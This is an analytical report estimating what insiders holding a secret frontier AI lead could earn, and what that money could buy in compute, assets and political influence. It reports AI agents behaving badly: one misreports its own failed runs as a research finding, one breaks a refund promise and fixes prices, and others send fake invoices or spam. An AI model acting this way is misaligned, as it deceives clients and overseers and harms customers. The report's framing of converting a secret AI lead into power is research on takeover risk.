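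Mercor's customers are also unusual. A handful of AI developers with billions to spend wanted as much expert work as they could get because their own models couldn't do it. An AI contractor couldn't honestly sell them its output as human work. Surge AI, a competitor that started in 2020, took about four years to reach annual revenue of more than $1 billion, in 2024. Ordinary corporate clients are likely to buy more slowly.

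### Trust and security reviews

Before large companies let a new supplier handle important data or software, they usually ask for references, legal terms and evidence of security. They often ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor checks how well the supplier's security controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A firm that starts when its lead begins couldn't have one in seven weeks.

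Lovable avoided part of this delay by selling to individuals first. People can try it for free, then pay from $25 a month, with no contract to negotiate. Chief executive Anton Osika told Nolan that about half of customers had company accounts, mostly because one person started using Lovable and brought it to work. Some of these accounts later grew into deals worth millions of dollars. According to Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), the company reached staff at half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, within a year.

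That kind of spread is quick, but it brings in small payments at first and leaves security questions for later. Co-founder Fabian Hedin said large companies come to Lovable with thousands of apps their staff have already made and ask what to do with them (Constantin, 2026, *Now you can have an agent navigate it*). Lovable then works with their technology chiefs to decide who may build what and which data each app can reach. Hedin said security teams sometimes worry about all the new code, "rightfully so". Lovable has had at least one serious security lapse, a fault that left chat histories and source code from public projects open to other users for about ten weeks.

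Software written by an unknown AI would raise the same concerns, and the holder couldn't answer them fully without describing the model. An established developer has an easier time because many large companies have already approved it as a supplier. Insiders' realistic customers are individuals and small businesses, at least in the first few months.

Government work is slower still because agencies usually have to invite and compare bids. They often consider how well each bidder performed on past contracts, and a new firm has no record to show. It could work for an existing contractor instead, but that contractor would take part of the fee and would want to know who was doing the work.

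Even when a client agrees quickly, the holder may not profit from the AI's speed. Many IT contracts pay by the hour, so a supplier that finishes in a tenth of the time earns a tenth as much for the job. The holder would need fixed-price jobs or clients willing to pay for results. Such contracts exist, but both sides have to agree in advance on what counts as finished, and the supplier pays for any rework.

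### How long payment takes

Payment times vary a lot between routes. Lovable's customers pay for subscriptions and credits by card, so the money arrives within days, although payment processors sometimes hold back part of a new seller's takings in case of refunds. Steam pays game developers monthly, around the end of the month after the sale. US agencies generally have 30 days to pay a proper invoice. Accenture's clients take longer, paying on average about 47 days after the work.

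On Accenture's terms, a contractor that started work on the first day of a seven-week lead would have been paid for only two days of work by the end of it. In longer windows, the delay takes a steady proportion of the total. If sales double every *T* months and clients pay *D* months late, the cash received so far is roughly

*cash* = *sales* × 2^(−*D*/*T*).

When sales double every two months and customers pay after a month and a half, the contractor has received about 59% of what it has billed. The rest arrives later, even if a rival has caught up by then. The delay hardly matters to a company with billions in the bank, but it matters much more to insiders who need each payment to buy more computing.

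The Omega Team story assumed that clients paid after about eight hours. Upwork's terms for hourly work are more realistic. It bills clients weekly and releases the money ten days after the week ends, so a freelancer waits about two weeks on average. If the team began with $15,000 and doubled its money with every payment, it would have about $120,000 after six weeks, compared with $340,000 after less than two days in the story.

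### Prices that fall as supply rises

Competition pushes prices down even for leading AI companies. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, a loss Anthropic could easily absorb because usage was growing so fast. A new software seller with only one product could lose a much larger share of its revenue if a competitor copied that product.

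In contract work, a very productive AI would lower prices by itself, much as a large trader moves the price of a share. Suppose clients spend a fixed total of *R* a month on a type of work, whatever the price. If the AI does *s* times as much work as all the human suppliers together, the price falls to 1/(1 + *s*) of its old level, and the AI's revenue is

*R* × *s*/(1 + *s*).

An AI that matches the human suppliers' output earns half the spending. If it does four times as much work, it earns 80%, so its revenue rises by 60% while its computing costs quadruple. If *R* is total spending, *s* is the AI's output as a multiple of the human suppliers' output, and *c* is the computing cost of matching their output, the AI's profit peaks at (√*R* − √*c*)² when *s* = √(*R*/*c*) − 1.

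Clients spend about $333 million a month on Upwork. If computing cost a tenth of the old price, the most profitable choice would be for the AI to do a little over twice as much work as all the human freelancers. That work would bring in about $228 million a month and require $72 million of computing, leaving about $156 million before Upwork's fees. This would be an enormous income for a few insiders but a minor addition for Anthropic, which has sales of more than $5.5 billion a month.

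Even $156 million is a generous ceiling, since it assumes that an AI could do every job on the platform and that clients would accept it at once. Other assumptions lower the estimate, since clients might buy more work as it became cheaper, and human freelancers would leave as pay fell, which would keep prices higher. The profit also depends on having no competitor with an equally good AI contractor, because each company would have a reason to undercut the other until prices approached the cost of computing.

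## Tests of AI agents that trade, run businesses and do paid work

The estimate of $156 million a month from Upwork assumed that an AI could do every job on the platform. In the best available test of this kind of work, the leading model completed about 41% of projects to a client's standard in November 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent about a year earlier. Agents did much worse when people gave them money and told them to make more. Most lost money in short trading contests, and seven agents that tried to start businesses in 2026 earned nothing.

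### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median job paid $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. Some very large jobs raised the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and works without human help. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of jobs they accept.

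| Model | Released | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the first leader | 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | by October 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last three scores come from comparisons that Anthropic published, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

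Better models account for only part of the rise, because the later agents also had a more generous set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it had no more objections. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

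At those prices, Fable 5 would have been hard to run at a profit. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average fee. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the figure would be about $360. Most projects finished below the limit, and a developer running its own model wouldn't pay the public price, so the real cost could be far lower.

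A contractor also has to know which pieces of work are good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 8.3%. More than half of the projects it passed were therefore unacceptable to them. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was malformed. A few insiders would need skilled people to check the work, which would limit how many jobs they could take.

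But a contractor can choose its jobs. Scale Labs found that early successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The newer models didn't do worse on projects that took professionals longer, so a contractor could look for large, well-paid jobs within the fields where its model was reliable.

The RLI leaves out work that requires talking to clients or waiting months to see results. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tests like this one use tasks too self-contained to show that an AI could replace a whole profession. A secret venture wouldn't need to replace one, but it would have to find clients, agree on what they wanted and handle complaints, none of which the RLI measures.

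### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, which depends more on context and judgment. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to a human employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

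An agent that scores 65% still needs someone to find and fix its mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A client who relied on that analysis could have made an expensive mistake.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met its employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

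This looks much worse than 41% on the RLI, but the test excludes at least one job that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models master them, models could keep failing the test while doing a growing share of the organisation's work.

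In a software or consulting venture, imperfect work can still be valuable if a person corrects it. A company with a secret lead would have plenty of skilled staff to do this, but a few insiders would have to do it themselves or hire people, who might then learn about the model.

### Shops and small businesses

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It sets prices, orders stock, and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

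All the leading models made money. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 Pro with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. GPT-5.4 later reached $6,144, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

Some of the agents' methods would be risky outside a simulation. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay. In a separate version of the simulation with several competing machines, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Real customers can dispute card payments, and price-fixing is illegal.

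One AI agent ran a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000, and another acted as chief executive. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. The test predates Opus 4.6, so newer models might do better.

A more recent test gave agents a wider choice of business. Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), the models had no revenue. They spent $360 on purchases and ran up $2,833 in computing costs, which was more than the $2,100 they started with between them.

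AI Daily Digest (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in fake invoices, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and Meta's Muse did nothing for more than 40 hours. These failures had more to do with judgment than with technical skill. A human partner could have stopped the invoices and restarted the idle agent.

Three days is also very little time to start a business, and many people with $300 would have earned nothing either. Even Lovable sold only about $600,000 in its first seven weeks. The test is good evidence against letting current agents manage money unsupervised, but it doesn't rule out a profitable business in which people choose the product and the AI builds it.

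### Trading contests

Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1, is the best-known trading contest for language models. In its first season, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks, ending on November 3, 2025. All received the same instructions, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

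| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 each to trade US shares from November 20 to December 3, 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.20 made a profit. Qwen3 Max, which had won the first season, lost money.

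Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. Traders often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, *S*, which is the average yearly return above the interest on safe assets, divided by the yearly volatility of returns. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of doing worse than safe assets over *t* years is

Φ(−*S*√*t*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Sharpe ratio of 2 is very good for a fund, but a trader that good would still fall behind in about 35% of two-week contests and 23% of seven-week ones. The holder of a secret lead might therefore not know whether its model could trade well until the lead was nearly over. If it made thousands of small, separate trades, it would find out sooner because the luck would average out faster.

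In its post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 promised more statistical rigour in later seasons. It used real money because simulated trading doesn't reveal all the difficulties of carrying out trades.

Live contests also avoid a serious problem with testing on historical prices. A 2026 model's training data includes the March 2020 market crash, so the model can appear to predict the crash when it is only reproducing that data. ThinkAdvisor (2026) notes that this makes the usual historical tests unreliable for language models. It also says live contests tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money.

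The strongest recent test that avoids this problem is probably one from the University of Hong Kong, published in July 2026. Agents built on ten families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, traded in live currency markets, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data, according to *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*. Qwen made the largest profit, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Qwen has now won two contests, but its loss on US shares makes it hard to argue that it is good at trading in general.

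### Forecasts that traders could use

An AI might be better at one type of forecast than at managing a whole portfolio. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared company earnings forecasts from the startup Samaya with Wall Street's estimates. Samaya beat Wall Street in 40 of 50 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of a result at least that good would be about 1 in 84,000.

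But a coin toss is too easy a comparison. Large US companies report higher earnings than analysts expect about three-quarters of the time. Someone who added a little to every Wall Street estimate would therefore usually be more accurate than Wall Street, without knowing anything about the companies. Experienced investors already allow for this, so a more accurate earnings forecast doesn't necessarily predict how the share price will move.

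Forecasts of company takeovers are easier to compare with market prices. If a buyer offers $50 a share and the shares would fall to $35 without a deal, a price of $47 implies a probability of

(47 − 35) / (50 − 35) = 80%

that the deal will go through. If a model correctly puts the probability at 90%, each share is worth $48.50 on average, a gain of about 3% before interest and trading costs. But if the deal fails, the trader loses $12 a share, or about 26%.

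The newsletter AI Street reported that an AI at the hedge fund Balyasny beat the market's odds on merger deals (Robinson, 2026, *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*). This is better evidence of trading skill than beating analysts, because the odds come from prices at which people can trade, but it doesn't show how much Balyasny earned. Only a limited number of takeovers are in progress at any time, and many take months to finish, so a seven-week lead could end before they do.

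Balyasny evidently sees some potential in AI trading. McMurray reports in *Balyasny reshuffled its applied AI team* that the firm moved its head of applied AI research, Peter Anderson, into a job running "autonomous strategies" for its share-trading business.

Other traders have access to the same public models, and many have better data. Robinson reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater's AI draws on more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources and the firm's own research, and helps generate forecasts and investment signals. Firms like this soon trade away most of the profit from any pattern a released model can find, so the poor results of public models are only weak evidence that a secret model would do poorly too. But a secret model would have to beat firms that combine slightly older models with much better data.

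### What a few months' lead adds

On the RLI, a lead of a few months has recently been very large. Hinchcliffe estimates that the best score has doubled about every three months. If we assume that pace and start from Fable 5.2's 41.3%, this is how a rival at various distances behind would do:

| Rival's lag | Rival's automation rate | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 28% | 1.5 times as many projects |
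| Four months | 16% | 2.5 times as many |
| Seven months | 8% | 5 times as many |
| Twelve months | 3% | 16 times as many |

The trend can't continue for long, since another four months at that pace would take the score past 100%. As scores approach 100%, a lead of the same length will let its holder complete fewer additional projects. Improvements in the set-up also contributed to the recent gains, so the models themselves improved somewhat more slowly than the scores.

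Individual releases can differ a lot from the trend. When Fable 5.2 launched on November 9, it completed about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe gives their ECI scores as about 174 and 169, a gap equal to four months of progress at the recent rate, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. By November 17, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI. OpenAI had largely closed the gap in general ability within about a week of Fable 5.2's public launch.

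A seven-week lead amounts to only about two points on the ECI, which is close to the smallest difference the index can measure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, and that two-point disagreement is as large as a typical lead. Lee also found that Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by three points on software engineering despite trailing overall, so the developer with the best general model might not have the best one for a software business.

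METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much faster people work with a newer model. It randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

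If the same advantage applied to building a software product, two months of development would take about five weeks. This would help a lot in a seven-month window, but it wouldn't make customers sign contracts or pay invoices sooner. METR's result comes from a pilot with one coding task, and most businesses involve a wider range of work.

Gains in the simulated shop were smaller and less regular. GPT-5.4 finished with 71% more money than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. But it made less than Opus 4.6, which was a month older.

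There is no comparable series for trading. Grok 4.20 made money in the second Alpha Arena season while the older Grok 4 lost it, but a single two-week contest is far too little evidence to estimate a rate of improvement. The agents also traded very small sums. An agent that turned $10,000 into $12,000 would have shown some ability to trade, but orders that small barely move prices, so we could infer almost nothing from its profit about what it could earn with $10 billion.

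## What compute, political influence and physical assets cost, and how long they take to obtain

If a secret lead earned its holder $1 billion, the money could rent a very large computing cluster for a little over three weeks or pay for about a twentieth of an advanced chip factory. It would also be more than three times what the biggest donor spent on the 2024 US elections. A donation could arrive within a day and the cluster might be running within two months, but the factory would take years.

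This price list starts with what a buyer can get soonest:

| Purchase | Price | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the largest US political donor of 2024 | $290 million | Days |
| A frontier training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Weeks or months, once the chips are in place |
| A year's rental of a large cluster | $11 billion to $37 billion | About two months, if an owner has spare chips |
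| 10,000 basic humanoid robots | $160 million | Months to more than a year |
| 100,000 small attack drones | About $330 million | About a year, for a government |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | $35 billion to $60 billion | One to 3.6 years |
| An advanced chip factory | $20 billion or more | Two to four years |
| A mid-sized state's armed forces | $12 billion to $23 billion a year | Many years, starting from nothing |

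Most of the prices are from 2025 and 2026, but the donation and defence figures are from 2024.

### The price of a gigawatt

Companies describe the size of an AI data centre by the electrical power it can use. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity makes up roughly $590 million of the running cost, based on Epoch AI's power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumptions about usage and cooling.

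Other estimates differ by tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is allowing for later, more expensive chips. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks of servers.

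To compare buying with renting, we need to turn the purchase price into a yearly cost. If *K* is the price, *r* the yearly cost of capital and *n* the number of years the equipment lasts, then

*yearly cost* = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)).

Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost 24% of their purchase price per year, and that buildings, which last longer, cost 13%. With running costs, the total is about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. It would be $13 billion if the servers and networking lasted only three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven. A buyer who needed the chips for just a few months would still have to pay the full price upfront and hope to resell them.

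At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million per rack, which includes a share of the building and power equipment, $1 billion buys about 170 racks, or roughly 12,000 chips at 72 per rack. That would be a lot of computing power for a few insiders, but less than 3% of a one-gigawatt site.

The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and has an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a copy would cost about $36 billion.

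Four of the biggest technology companies plan as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, so a secret venture that earned $1 billion could match their spending for about twelve hours. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

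### A training run and the research behind it

A single training run costs much less than a data centre because it uses the chips for only part of their working life. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including energy and a share of the hardware's price. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Training can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

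A developer needs many experiments to work out what to train. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), enough for about 20 runs at $500 million each. In an older Epoch AI study, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

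The profits from a secret lead might therefore pay for one more large training run, but they probably wouldn't sustain a frontier research programme. Insiders who wanted to fund a run would also have to find chips, data and experienced engineers outside their employer.

### Renting a cluster

Renting is the only quick way to get this much computing power. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. It paid a lower rate in May and June while SpaceX made the capacity available, according to a Chinese report on the companies' filings, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic was therefore paying the full rate about two months after signing.

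SpaceX could move that fast because it had chips it wasn't using well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. A buyer can't count on another owner having the same problem when the buyer needs chips.

Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is $15 billion over a full year, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent more compute. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the compute. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

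These contracts are fairly easy to leave, but they still require a large minimum payment. Musk described Anthropic's original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, which a large AI company could pay from its cash but a few insiders couldn't. The owner could also give notice, take the chips back and rent them to a competitor. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, though, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other.

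Almost anyone can rent smaller amounts of compute, but the price varies a lot. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting chips has risen this year while the prices customers pay for AI have fallen. In June, Mantell and Stewart described an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold.

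The shortage may have eased since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30% in November as Anthropic handed some chips back. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some startups rented more than they can use. A sudden order for a large cluster would probably be easier to fill now than in the spring, but Google reportedly still wants more capacity from SpaceX, so there may not be a general surplus.

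### How debt and leases stretch a buyer's money

An established company can control far more computing power than it could buy with its own cash. The best-documented example is Anthropic's lease of more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains in detail. It works like this:

1. Anthropic promises to rent the equipment for five years.
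2. A company set up only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and uses it to buy the equipment.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over just over a year, as the equipment arrives. So nobody has to pay for chips still on order, and the lenders can always seize roughly enough equipment to cover the loan if the borrower defaults.

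This arrangement takes little cash at first. If the average interest rate were 6%, then by the earlier formula, repaying $34.5 billion over five years would cost about $8.2 billion a year, or $680 million a month. Anthropic could therefore use equipment worth about four times its first full year of payments. A buyer with $1 billion could make about six weeks of payments on the whole system, but no lender would agree to the deal unless it expected to receive the remaining four years and ten months of payments.

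Broadcom's backing made the borrowing cheaper. Investors charged 5.75% on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Part of the difference comes from the backed lenders also being first in line for repayment.

Anthropic financed the data centres for these chips in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will rent it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. The financing for the chips and data centres together raised nearly $50 billion, and Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term.

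Later deals are larger. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* reports $71 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's chips in two months. Nvidia has promised to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio that will use only Nvidia equipment. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are in progress.

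Even the richest technology companies now rely on outside money. Capital spending at the five biggest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations is growing by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares. Meta put its $27 billion Hyperion campus into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture owes the debt and Meta rents the campus from it, according to *The economics of the AI boom*.

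The promises behind this borrowing can become a burden. Anthropic's November filings put its future commitments, mostly for computing, first at $895.4 billion and then at $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion, more than half of the company's cash, falls due in the year from the end of September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) says that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel. But Kahn points out that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it. A company with commitments this large would struggle to keep its best model off the market for long.

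Insiders or a new company would have much more trouble borrowing, because lenders want years of reliable future income and a secret lead may last only weeks. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt because its customers have top credit ratings. Investors in its ordinary bonds, which lack that backing, now want 15% or 16%. On $1 billion of debt, that difference adds at least $80 million a year in interest. Credit may also be getting more expensive for everyone. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports rising interest rates and growing scepticism among investors in chip loans.

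### Why building a data centre takes longer than a year

Most large AI data centers take between just over a year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Colossus 2 had the fastest projected schedule for reaching a gigawatt, at 12 months, which few companies could match. These times exclude the planning and negotiations that come before construction.

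Epoch AI estimates these dates from satellite images and permits. It normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished to install racks, wiring and networks before operation begins. At that pace, a buyer of an empty building that already had a roof, power and cooling would still wait about five months, longer than two of the four lead windows used here.

Getting power for a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. According to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits, studies and construction. Transmission lines take about a decade, and the backlog for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s. Meta has put chips in tents in Ohio to save time, but the local utility had to pause new data-centre connections because it couldn't keep up.

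A buyer can sometimes skip part of the queue by paying to take over a site that already has a power connection. This is one reason Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers at once, each with its own land, permits and electricity supply. But such sites are limited, and a buyer with $10 billion in new money would be competing with companies that started looking years earlier.

### What campaigns and lobbying cost

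Political spending is tiny by comparison. The research group OpenSecrets estimated the total cost of the 2024 federal elections, for president and Congress together, at nearly $16 billion. That's less than half the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. These are some other sums for comparison:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| All federal lobbying in 2024 | About $4.4 billion |
| Elon Musk's donations and spending, 2024 elections | About $290 million |
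| Timothy Mellon's donations, 2024 elections | Nearly $200 million |
| Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, 2024 elections | More than $130 million |
| Leading the Future, an AI industry committee, money raised in 2025 | $125 million |
| Meta's federal lobbying in 2024 | $24 million |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying in 2024 | $1.8 million |

Midterm elections cost less than presidential-year elections. OpenSecrets put the cost of the 2022 federal races at about $8.9 billion. For the 2026 cycle, the advertising tracker AdImpact forecast $10.8 billion in political advertising, but its figure includes state and local races.

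Anthropic could match the $290 million Musk spent in 2024 with about 0.2% of its cash. That would be a great deal of money for insiders, but they could reach it if a secret lead did very well. Supporters of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many state AI regulations, include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which takes the opposing side. New money from a secret lead would probably meet similar opposition, so some of it would only offset other people's spending.

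US law also limits what a person can give to a federal candidate, to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and bars companies from giving to federal candidates directly. People and companies can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign independently of candidates, unless the donor is a federal contractor or foreign national. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so a sudden gift of hundreds of millions of dollars would attract attention.

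The election calendar may matter more than any of these limits. The last federal general election was in November 2026 and the next is in November 2028, so a secret lead that began today and lasted a year would end well before the 2028 election. Its holder could still spend the profits later or support candidates in state elections in 2027.

### What political money changes

Candidates who spend more usually win, but this overstates the effect of money because donors prefer likely winners. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) reduces this bias by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other again with different spending. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, about $250,000 today, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point.

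Field experiments have found even smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 experiments on canvassing, calls, letters and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted people long before election day, but the effect usually faded before they voted.

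Television advertising may work slightly better. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighbouring US counties in different television markets, where people saw different numbers of advertisements for each party. A typical difference in advertising between counties changed the gap between the parties' vote shares by about half a percentage point. That's enough to decide a very close race, but not to make an unpopular candidate win.

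Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion in just over three months on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa. In 2025, Elon Musk and groups connected to him spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. These are two failures out of thousands of campaigns, but they show that a huge budget can't guarantee a win.

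Donations may have more effect on politicians than on voters. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely to arrange a meeting with a member of Congress or a senior aide. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

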